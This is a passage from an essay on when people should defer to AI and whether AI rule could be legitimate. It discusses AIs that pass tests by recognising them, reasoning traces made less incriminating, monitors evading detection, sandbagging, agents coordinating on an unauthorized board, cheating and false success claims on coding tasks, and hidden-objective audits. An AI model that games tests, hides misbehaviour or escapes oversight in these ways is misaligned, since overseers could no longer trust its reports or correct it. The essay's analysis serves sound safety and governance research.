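Their own proposal is about decisions. You defer to an expert if, whatever the decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own to make it. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust, which has to hold for every quantity X and every threshold t:

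Your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

It's also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

For example, suppose a finance ministry thinks there is a 50% chance of a recession next year. Its AI will put the chance at 90% if a recession is coming and at 20% if not. The ministry has to prepare for one outcome or the other, and it gains 1 unit if it chooses correctly and loses 1 if it doesn't. If it relies on its own estimate, its expected gain is zero. If it prepares for whichever outcome the AI rates as more likely, it will choose correctly in both cases and gain 1 unit, even though the AI is never certain.

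Hardly any adviser is better than you at everything, so most real deference is limited to particular subjects. Even within those subjects, your own judgement can be useful. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the same work, gives the example of a forecaster called Alice. You think there is a 40% chance of rain, and you know that when Alice says 75%, it actually rains 70% of the time. You would do better to bet with her probabilities than with your own, but better still to hear her forecast and correct it to 70%. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly recommends treating an AI's answer as part of your total evidence, not as a replacement for your judgement. One advantage is that people who keep weighing the evidence are less likely to lose their expertise.

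### Honesty and aims

The expert principle applies to what the expert believes, which may differ from what it tells you. If an AI announces a 90% chance of a recession whenever it is trying to get the ministry to act, the announcement gives no information about whether a recession is likely.

Dorst and his co-authors also assume that the expert supplies only the probabilities, while the person who defers supplies the values that determine which outcome is best. Suppose the ministry's AI has the same accurate beliefs about recessions, but its goal is for the ministry to lose. If the AI makes the decision, it will prepare for the wrong outcome every time, and the value of deferring drops from a gain of 1 to a loss of 1.

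An AI in office would act on its own aims as well as its own forecasts. An excellent forecasting record would show that it was accurate, but would be only weak evidence that it was honest or wanted what the public wants. The mathematics of deference is therefore more useful for deciding whether to take an AI's advice on interest rates than for deciding whether to let it run the central bank.

### One rare decision

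Even if an AI has been honest and useful for years, a single rare decision can outweigh all of its ordinary ones. Suppose a government faces 1,000 ordinary decisions and gains 1 unit for each correct one. The AI gets 95% of them right and ministers get 80%, so deferring to the AI gains 950 − 800 = 150 units. The government also faces one rare decision, such as whether to treat a radar signal as an attack, and loses 100,000 units if the AI gets it wrong. If ministers would certainly get it right, deferring is better only if the AI's chance of getting it wrong is below 150/100,000, or 0.15%.

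To show this by testing, the government needs enough trials that an AI with a 0.15% failure rate would probably have failed at least once. The chance that such an AI gets through n independent trials without failing is 0.9985^n, which falls below 5% at 1,996 trials. The government therefore needs about 2,000 failure-free trials to be 95% confident, or about 3,160 trials if the AI fails once. The trials must be of the same rare kind, so the 1,000 ordinary decisions don't count.

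Ministers can also fail, and the AI only has to avoid being much worse than they are.

| Chance that ministers fail the rare decision | Highest acceptable chance for the AI | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15% | 1,996 |
| 1% | 1.15% | 259 |
| 5% | 5.15% | 57 |

This is the best reply to anyone who demands near-perfection from AI. But the human record in such crises is also short, so nobody knows which row applies, and no one should want even 57 real missile alerts to happen.

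A government could let the AI make the ordinary decisions and leave the rare one to ministers. It would gain the 150 units without the risk if somebody recognized the rare decision when it came. But some rare decisions look ordinary at first, and an AI that handled all the incoming information would largely determine what the ministers noticed.

### What a passed test is worth

Researchers can substitute simulated crises for real ones and run thousands overnight, but an AI may behave well because it is in a simulation.

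Suppose that before any testing you think an AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be a pretender, which would abuse real power but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If the pretender recognizes every test, it passes them all, as a trustworthy AI would, so after 2,000 passes you should still think there is a 50% chance that the AI is a pretender. A few dozen tests that the AI can't recognize would give you more evidence than any number of tests that it can. Even occasional failures to recognize a test help. If the pretender fails to recognize one test in ten and misbehaves on those, it passes each test with a probability of 0.9, and 62 passes in a row reduce the chance that the AI is a pretender to below 0.15%.

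Tests can mislead even if an AI isn't deceitful. It may never have had an army or a national budget, so neither the AI nor its makers can be sure what it would do with one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that researchers can't safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty in an interview, and then judge how much that reveals about what it would do in such a position.

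Failing a test of good behaviour is usually much better evidence about an AI than passing one. An AI that only pretends to be trustworthy has a reason to pass, but neither it nor a trustworthy AI has an obvious reason to fail.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Recognizing a test may also make a model behave better. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals by which Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to recognize tests, it misbehaved somewhat more in some of them.

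Many developers have hoped to detect bad intentions by reading a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while it works through a problem. In July 2025, more than 40 researchers from rival companies and universities called this a new opportunity, but a fragile one, because future training could make the traces less informative.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported such a change in GPT-6 Astra. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. They found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. Astra also stayed within its authorized limits better than Sol did, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about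 half as often.

These results are hard to interpret together. Half as many flags could mean that Astra misbehaved half as often, or that the monitors caught half as much of the same misbehavior. The monitors also see the model's actions, which are harder to disguise than its reasons, so the improvement is probably at least partly real. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a model could pass many of the published tests even if it were misaligned. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra deliberately and covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety work it didn't like, though this is an informed suspicion rather than a finding.

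The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had coordinated for several days on an unauthorized message board. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. That goal is less alarming than gaining power, but the attack compromised Hugging Face's systems just the same.

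OpenAI's *Path to Astra* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Even if that is right, the agents were dangerous in a setting where OpenAI had fewer safeguards because it thought the agents were isolated. People who test an AI before giving it power would also have to assume that they had isolated it.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some work on its models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Both companies could have been right, since their models were different, but there was no agreed standard of evidence for deciding when to stop.

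OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is evidence that testing works, since the company found the problem before release and gave up revenue to address it. It also shows that good results for one version don't guarantee good results for the next. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. A government that had come to trust that model would have had to establish trust in the update from scratch.

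### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model is doing by examining its internal calculations. If their methods worked well enough, they could detect a model that was only pretending to be trustworthy, even if it behaved well in tests.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the one that could only talk to it failed. Anthropic researchers had earlier trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger, and found that they could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave by applying a simple statistical test to its internal activity.

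Both experiments are encouraging, but the researchers planted the flaws themselves. A deliberately trained flaw may leave clearer traces than one that develops on its own, and the teams knew there was something to find. A superintelligence's internal activity might also correspond to ideas that people don't have words for.

*Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (Carlsmith 2025) gives a reason to expect otherwise. Models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so human notions of good and bad can shape their motives, and interpretability researchers have found many features in models that people can understand. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, also thinks people give alarming evidence more weight than reassuring evidence. Many became more worried when Microsoft's Sydney persona behaved erratically in 2023, so they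 should become less worried when later assistants don't. He is right, but ordinary conversations only show how a model behaves when it has little power and many users are watching it.

### AI that does alignment research

Human researchers may not find and correct these faults fast enough if AI improves as quickly as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, so the companies want AI to do part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten known faults, including flattery, deception and helping with harmful requests.

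For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to retrain a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents didn't know about. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times the size.

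Chen and his co-authors also paid 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the people could not. The agents' best method was also the highest scorer out of roughly 150, so part of its lead is probably luck. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

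The improvements may have made the models worse in other ways. The experiment excluded any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the check could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

Another experiment is closer to what the companies will need. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the Opus model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker AI can therefore improve a somewhat stronger one, at least on faults that an audit can measure.

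Chen and colleagues limit their claim to problems with a good test, and an AI pretending to be trustworthy is not such a problem. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards if a fault is new or too rare to measure. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Deferring in stages

Ryan Greenblatt wants people to hand over safety work to AIs gradually. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he describes a range that begins with treating every AI as a possible saboteur and checking its work. People might next trust AIs with particular tasks, such as running experiments, but keep making the strategic decisions. Under full deference, AIs would do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing the dangers and choosing a strategy. People would still make the long-term decisions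 about values, such as how Earth should be governed.

Greenblatt hopes for what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AI that people rely on only has to be good enough to make its successor more trustworthy than itself, and the successor then does the same. He is fairly confident that something like this exists, but less sure how hard it would be to reach. He suggests that a reasonable target would be AIs with the ability and judgement of the best human safety experts.

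He also recommends handing over to AIs that are barely capable enough for the job, because a more capable AI is more likely to be scheming and harder to supervise. He worries that companies will postpone the handover because it sounds frightening but keep building more powerful models, which he thinks is worse than handing over sooner.

Greenblatt thinks the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, given a good start and a lead of perhaps a month over competitors, though he puts a question mark after the number. The estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, because the essay mostly assumes that somebody has already made sure the first AIs aren't scheming and that tests of them aren't badly misleading. He calls full deference in a hurry hugely risky and recommends it only if the alternatives are worse. He would much prefer more time. By his definition, people who had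 fully deferred would be in trouble if the AI turned out to be badly misaligned, so they would keep their authority over long-term decisions only as long as it was willing to obey.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith orders the stages of automation by how well people can check the results. Experiments and mathematical proofs come early, because experiments can fail and a computer can check a proof. Carlsmith proposes using this work to improve the methods for evaluating AI research, by examining both what an AI produces and how it produced it. With better methods, people could then rely on AI for conceptual questions, where there is no experiment to run.

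A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubts that safety work can keep pace with capabilities work this way. A company can use its revenue to tell whether its AI is becoming more capable, and can try again after a failure, but it must rely on fallible people to judge alignment and may not get a second attempt. If the reader is right, AI will speed up the dangerous research more than the safety research. Carlsmith's early stages would still be worthwhile, but they might not lead to the later ones in time.

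### Whether one AI can vouch for another

Under staged deference, people would trust an AI based on evidence that another AI helped to produce, which sounds circular. Bowkis and his co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a series that begins with people satisfying themselves that Agent 0 isn't scheming. Agent 0 then helps to produce the evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to a superintelligence.

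As long as people have their own grounds for trusting Agent 0, this is a chain rather than a circle like Good's docile machine. Its weakness is instead that errors accumulate. If each approval has a 1% chance of letting through a bad successor, the chance that none has got through is about 90% after ten generations and 60% after fifty. Greenblatt's basin would change this result. If each generation halved the risk for the next, starting from 1%, the chance that no bad successor ever got through would be about 98%, however long the chain became.

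The individual approvals may also be less reliable than they look. Suppose ten studies each have an 80% chance of exposing a scheming AI. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI personalities work, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless, the chance that all ten miss it is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect many such connections in research by AI agents, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. In the experiments by Chen and his co-authors, a monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran a method in the hope of a luckier score. But Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed each case, and it was also the model that had cheated.

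An AI can mislead people without wanting to, because developers train it on human approval, and the mistakes that survive training tend to be the ones people don't notice. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Researchers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they won't know the right answer when an AI gives them a thousand pages of argument that its successor is safe.

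Human science contains mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. That mistake did little harm in the decades it lasted, but if researchers wrongly approve a superintelligence, they may not be able to correct their error.

One remedy is to use checkers with different origins. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own. A company has no commercial reason to exaggerate a competitor's alignment, so this result is more credible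 than praise for its own product. However, both companies train on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so their models may share some blind spots.

Another remedy is to ask AI for work that people can check without trusting it. For example, if an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a simple program can check every step. Safety researchers could use AI in the same way wherever they can state precisely what they want to prove. So far nobody has stated precisely what it means for a system not to abuse power, let alone proved that a particular system meets that definition.

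Jan Leike of Anthropic is more hopeful, though he doesn't think researchers are ready to align an AI much smarter than people. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he describes a "much easier" goal, a model as good at alignment research as its makers and one "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. Anthropic's stated position is more cautious. In the statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei warns that people may not be able to trust an AI's alignment work, and repeats that the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision.

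Researchers could test Leike's goal on problems whose answers are already known. Bowkis and his co-authors suggest giving AI agents the early notes from finished research projects that the agents haven't seen, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the projects' actual ones. They also propose telling one AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while researchers, helped by other AIs, try to find them. The share of errors the researchers missed would give a measured figure to replace the 1% assumed above.

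## Whether government by a competent AI could be legitimate

Legitimacy is the right to rule, which is different from the ability to rule well. An AI that passed every test and meant well might lack that right, just as a thief who invested your savings better than you would have still has no claim to them.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority suits an AI ruler unusually well. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. An authority's orders bind you if following them would help you act on the reasons you already have better than relying on your own judgement would. He called this the normal justification thesis.

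Suppose some farmers share an underground water supply during a drought, and none of them wants it to run dry. Each week, a farmer has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether it is safe to irrigate, and an AI has a 90% chance. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 42% of weeks, and the AI is right in six out of seven of those. A farmer who always obeys the AI is right 90% of the time. If he overrules it in half of their disagreements, picked at random, he is right only 75% of the time. This is why Raz thinks that an order should replace your own judgement rather than merely add to it. The farmer needs good grounds for thinking that the AI judges better than he would, but he doesn't need to understand hydrology.

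In Raz's theory, authority varies from person to person. A government may have authority over most people about the safety of medicines, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than its officials. If an AI knew more than every expert, its authority would have no such exceptions.

Raz also requires that acting on the right reasons be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for yourself. *The Service Conception* calls this the independence condition. An AI might choose a better husband for you than you would, but most people think you should still make the choice yourself. Some political matters, such as water quotas, mainly need to be decided well. Others, such as abortion or going to war, may be ones a people should decide for itself even if it decides badly. Raz gives no formula for telling the two kinds apart, so two people could both accept his theory and disagree about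 most of what an AI may decide.

Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. A military junta, for instance, might set better water quotas than parliament, but few people would conclude that it had the right to set them. Raz revisited his account in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), where he acknowledged that many people had found it implausible and that it might seem too thin. He changed parts of it and defended the rest.

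### "What makes you boss?"

The best-known reply to rule by experts comes from David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better, but he denies that those people should therefore rule. He calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A writer at the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives the example of his sister-in-law, a dietitian, who knows better than he does what he should eat but isn't entitled to control his meals.

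Estlund debated this in Cato Unbound (2006) with the economist Bryan Caplan, who was willing to give economists more political power. Estlund argued that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. Even if economists know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and Estlund considered that enough to defeat their claim to authority.

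An AI could therefore be competent and well-meaning and still fail Estlund's test. Suppose a citizen suspects that the company that trained the AI gave it a subtle bias. If nobody can show her otherwise, her doubt is reasonable even if mistaken. But better evidence could remove such doubts. In *On Bosses*, Estlund says that his question isn't rhetorical and that some bosses can be legitimate, so his objection doesn't permanently rule out an AI boss.

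Caplan replied in Cato Unbound that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objection would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement, because reasonable people can doubt that majorities should rule. Estlund's best defence is that majority rule gives people less to object to, since it doesn't require anyone to accept that somebody else is wiser. But Estlund doesn't think fairness alone is enough, because tossing a coin would also be fair. He thinks democracy must also make better decisions than a coin would. If competence counts towards legitimacy, an AI vastly more competent than parliament would have at least some case for governing.

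In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff argues that an expert's authority can be justified only as a remedy for people's unreliability, and that this justification fails if obeying the expert leaves them with much the same problem. For example, voters who can't judge interest rates might obey an AI that can. They would then have to judge whether its latest version was still trustworthy and whether it was staying within its remit, which may be harder than judging interest rates.

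### Decisions that citizens cannot follow or contest

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people must be able to understand and take part in the procedures that govern them. He argues that algocracy, or rule by algorithm, may prevent this even as it produces better results. Sometimes the obstacle is secrecy, which a government can end by publishing how the system works. In other cases, nobody could follow the system even with full access to it. Danaher doubts that either resisting or accommodating such systems would work well. Resisting them would mean giving up their benefits. Accommodating them might involve having people review their decisions, but reviewers who can't follow the reasoning could do little to check them.

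Suppose an AI refuses a woman a disability benefit. According to a report on US federal agencies cited in Gilad Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the law generally requires officials to explain such refusals, but many advanced AI tools are not fully explainable. If the AI refused her because of her savings, she can take her bank statements to a tribunal. If it refused her because of a pattern across thousands of variables, she has no document with which to contest the decision. A well-meaning AI could restrict itself to rules that people can contest, but it would probably make more mistakes. Abiri proposes that the public write the principles that govern AI and that special courts interpret them. Citizens would then have a say in the rules, but they would still have to find out whether the AI was following them.

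Tony Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Opacity alone doesn't distinguish an AI from a human government, since few citizens understand the tax code. But those citizens can hire an accountant who does understand it, whereas no human expert could follow a superintelligence's reasoning.

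Rost sets six conditions for giving an AI a role in government. It must be legitimate and accountable, people must be able to correct it and contest what it does, its powers must be limited, and the arrangement must withstand shocks. He concludes that a superintelligence would fail four of them, even with limited authority. He thinks better institutions might keep its powers limited and help the arrangement withstand shocks, but that political philosophers need new theories for how to justify its decisions to people who can't understand them and how to prevent domination.

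"Domination" here has the philosopher Philip Pettit's meaning of being exposed to power you can't control, even if nobody uses it against you. For example, a slave is dominated even if his master never interferes with him. By this standard, an AI that people can't control dominates them however good its intentions are.

Rost also argues that the safeguards would weaken together, because they all rely on people's ability to oversee the AI. His test is very strict, though, since failing any one condition disqualifies an arrangement, yet he concedes that existing bodies of this kind, such as central banks and constitutional courts, don't meet all six perfectly.

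### Whether self-government is worth more than good government

In November 2026, Dario Amodei denied that he favours a handover, in a statement that NDTV Profit reproduces in full. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have said for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but would put self-determination before efficiency even if it were true, and he thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

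He is right about this argument, but much of the usual case against autocracy doesn't apply to a competent, well-meaning AI. Dictators steal, jail their critics and leave chaos when they die, and such an AI need not do any of these. The comparison with autocracy therefore depends entirely on how much self-government is worth for its own sake. It also doesn't cover every form of AI government. If voters elected Scott Alexander's President Claude and could replace it after four years, it would be no more an autocrat than a human president.

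Ruxandra Teslo's complaint is closer to the case Amodei has in mind. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Her question about democracy has an answer in the milder of Alexander's visions, where people would still make the laws, but not in the one she mostly discusses, where an AI arranges the world as it sees fit.

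Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay compares the demand for human rulers to nationalism, a comparison with some historical support. From the late twelfth century, many self-governing Italian cities hired their chief magistrate, the *podestà*, from another city, because an outsider belonged to none of the local factions.

But they usually appointed him for a year or less and audited his conduct before he could go home. They would accept a ruler who wasn't one of their own, as long as he answered to them. Alexander's comparison therefore doesn't address the concern of people who want to be able to dismiss whoever governs them. Sharing a nationality with a ruler doesn't make people self-governing either, since most citizens of a dictatorship share one with the dictator.

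John Stuart Mill gave a further reason to value self-government in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought that people ruled by even a perfectly good and all-seeing despot would become passive, because people don't bother to think about public questions when their opinion changes nothing. A well-meaning AI might notice this and leave some decisions to people for their own good, but it would still decide how much practice in governing they got.

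Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, makes a religious version of the objection. In the Axios interview that Maria Curi describes in *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us* (2026), he called AI a question of "man versus machine". The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dominion in Genesis was "given to humanity, not to robots, not to agents". He was explaining why so many people hate AI, which he attributed to a fear of losing control. He doesn't object to delegation itself, since Maryland uses AI to help children get summer food benefits.

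Moore didn't develop this into a theory of legitimacy, but one follows fairly easily. If people hold their dominion in trust from God, they have no right to give it away, however they vote. John Locke argued similarly in the seventeenth century that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because his life belongs to God. An atheist has no reason to accept the premise, but Estlund's test is whether reasonable citizens could reject an AI's claim to rule, and many may do so on religious grounds. According to Mint's *AI has a god problem*, Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical to AI in May 2026, and the National Association of Evangelicals later issued its own policy statement.

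### Voting for a permanent handover

Estlund points out that most people never consented to the government they live under. An AI that won a referendum would therefore have more consent behind it than most states do, though the vote might not settle whether its rule was legitimate.

Ferrara, one of the cities that had hired outsiders, held something like this vote in 1264. An assembly of citizens made the young Obizzo d'Este permanent lord of the city, and his family ruled it until 1598. A chronicler of the time described the assembly as stage-managed. Even if it had been fair, it would be strange to say that someone born in 1500 had consented to the family's rule.

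Mill's argument about slavery in *On Liberty* (1859) applies to the voters themselves. He thought society should refuse to enforce a contract in which somebody sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect a person's choices because we value his liberty, and this choice ends his liberty, so the reason for respecting it no longer applies. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free". Similarly, a referendum has authority because people have a right to govern themselves, and a vote to hand government to an AI permanently would end that right.

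The comparison is inexact because a slave works for his master, while a well-meaning AI would work for the citizens. But Mill's argument depends on how much freedom a person gives up, not on how kind the master is. It is therefore much stronger against Alexander's godlike AI than against his Night Watchman, which would leave most decisions to people.

Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery, but even on his view they could not sell anyone else. If 99.9% of humanity voted for a permanent handover, the vote would still subject about 8 million people to it against their will. People who lose an ordinary election have reason to accept the result partly because they may win the next one, but no later election could reverse a permanent handover.

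The electorate also changes. If people vote from age 18 to 80 and are spread evenly across those ages, half of the voters will be new after 31 years, and all of them will be after 62. Thomas Jefferson made a similar calculation from the mortality tables of 1789 and arrived at 19 years. He argued that "the earth belongs to the living" and concluded that every constitution should expire after that time.

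Hardly any country has followed his advice, and constitutions bind people who never voted for them. But those people can usually amend their constitution. Germany's is a partial exception, since it forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. That clause limits later generations to protect their power to choose, which a permanent handover to an AI would take away.

Defenders of a handover can reply that refusing one may be just as irreversible. If an AI guardian would have prevented a permanent dictatorship, people born under the dictator will wish their grandparents had voted for the handover. This is a serious reason for a handover, but it appeals to consequences and has little to do with consent. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why avoiding the danger justifies ruling people who never agreed, and why a temporary grant of power would not be enough.

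### Whether consent is free when the AI persuades better

Voters also have to make up their own minds, which may be difficult if the AI argues better than anyone who disagrees with it. The best evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that first appeared in June 2026. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

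In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a later experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

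| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to different groups of people. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

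The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very bad at noticing when claims were false.

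When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations. This fading is reassuring for ordinary politics, where voters who regret a choice can vote again a few years later, but it would not protect against a permanent handover, because the AI's supporters would need to win only once.

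The experiments also differ from a referendum because the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody argued the other side. In a real campaign, people would hear from friends they trust and from opponents who also used AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides have equal access to AI, the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for.

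An AI's influence over voters could cast doubt on their consent to its rule even if it didn't coerce them and told the truth, as a well-meaning AI presumably would. In English law, if a client makes a large gift to his solicitor, the courts presume undue influence unless the solicitor can show that the client decided freely, usually after independent advice. The presumption applies even to an honest solicitor, because he has great influence over his client and benefits from the gift. An AI that asked for permanent authority would be in the same position with a whole electorate, and voters might struggle to find independent advice if most of their other advisers were AIs too.

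A referendum law could ban AI from campaigning for its own authority or limit it to human speed, a limit that removed its advantage over the coached debaters. Neither rule would cover the years of ordinary conversations that voters had already had with AI. Amodei's preferred use of AI, helping citizens find common ground, would add to those conversations. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of many such conversations add up, or fade as quickly as the effect of one.

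## Keeping the power to take decisions back

Voters who hand decisions to an AI only temporarily can still lose the power to take them back. A law that lets parliament dismiss the AI at any time may stay in force for decades after parliament has become unable to use it.

### How a right to revoke stops working

Suppose parliament votes to replace the AI that runs the finance ministry's budget with human officials. The officials may have forgotten how to write a budget. Some evidence of how fast people can lose a skill comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using an AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, so a change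 in the patients could explain part of the drop.

The loss may also be hard to notice. A reader of the essay *Three Thoughts on Civilisational Handoff* pointed out in a comment that people learn to judge difficult work by doing it. Officials who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose that skill, and their reviews can sound competent long after they can no longer do the work themselves. If the AI performs well, nothing exposes the problem, and paying people to stay in practice looks wasteful. The ministry could have its staff write a complete budget every few years and compare it with the AI's, but a finance minister looking for savings would probably cut that exercise early.

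Skilled officials are of little use if too many public services depend on the AI. If pensions, tax collection and hospital purchasing all run through it, a minister who is sure it is making bad decisions may still keep it, because a month without pensions would be worse.

Software can act too fast for people to stop it in time, even when they have both the skill and the right to intervene. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The firm owned the software and could stop it at any time, but its staff spent about 45 minutes working out what was wrong, and one of their attempted repairs made things worse. Knight lost more than $460 million.

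Somebody also has to enforce a dismissal. When the governor of Arkansas defied a federal court in 1957 and kept nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to get them in. If AI ran the army, the police and the payment network, a court that ordered the AI's removal would need the AI to carry out the order. An obedient AI would do so, but people want the right to dismiss it mainly in case it disobeys.

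Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing over trust, which means putting AIs in a position to do people great harm, from handing over decisions, which means that AIs make the choices in practice. He compares handing over decisions to a child king relying on a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. Kokotajlo expects those in charge of AI to hand over trust too early, while the AIs are still dangerous, and decisions too late, after human approval has come to mostly slow things down.

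### Deliberate lock-in

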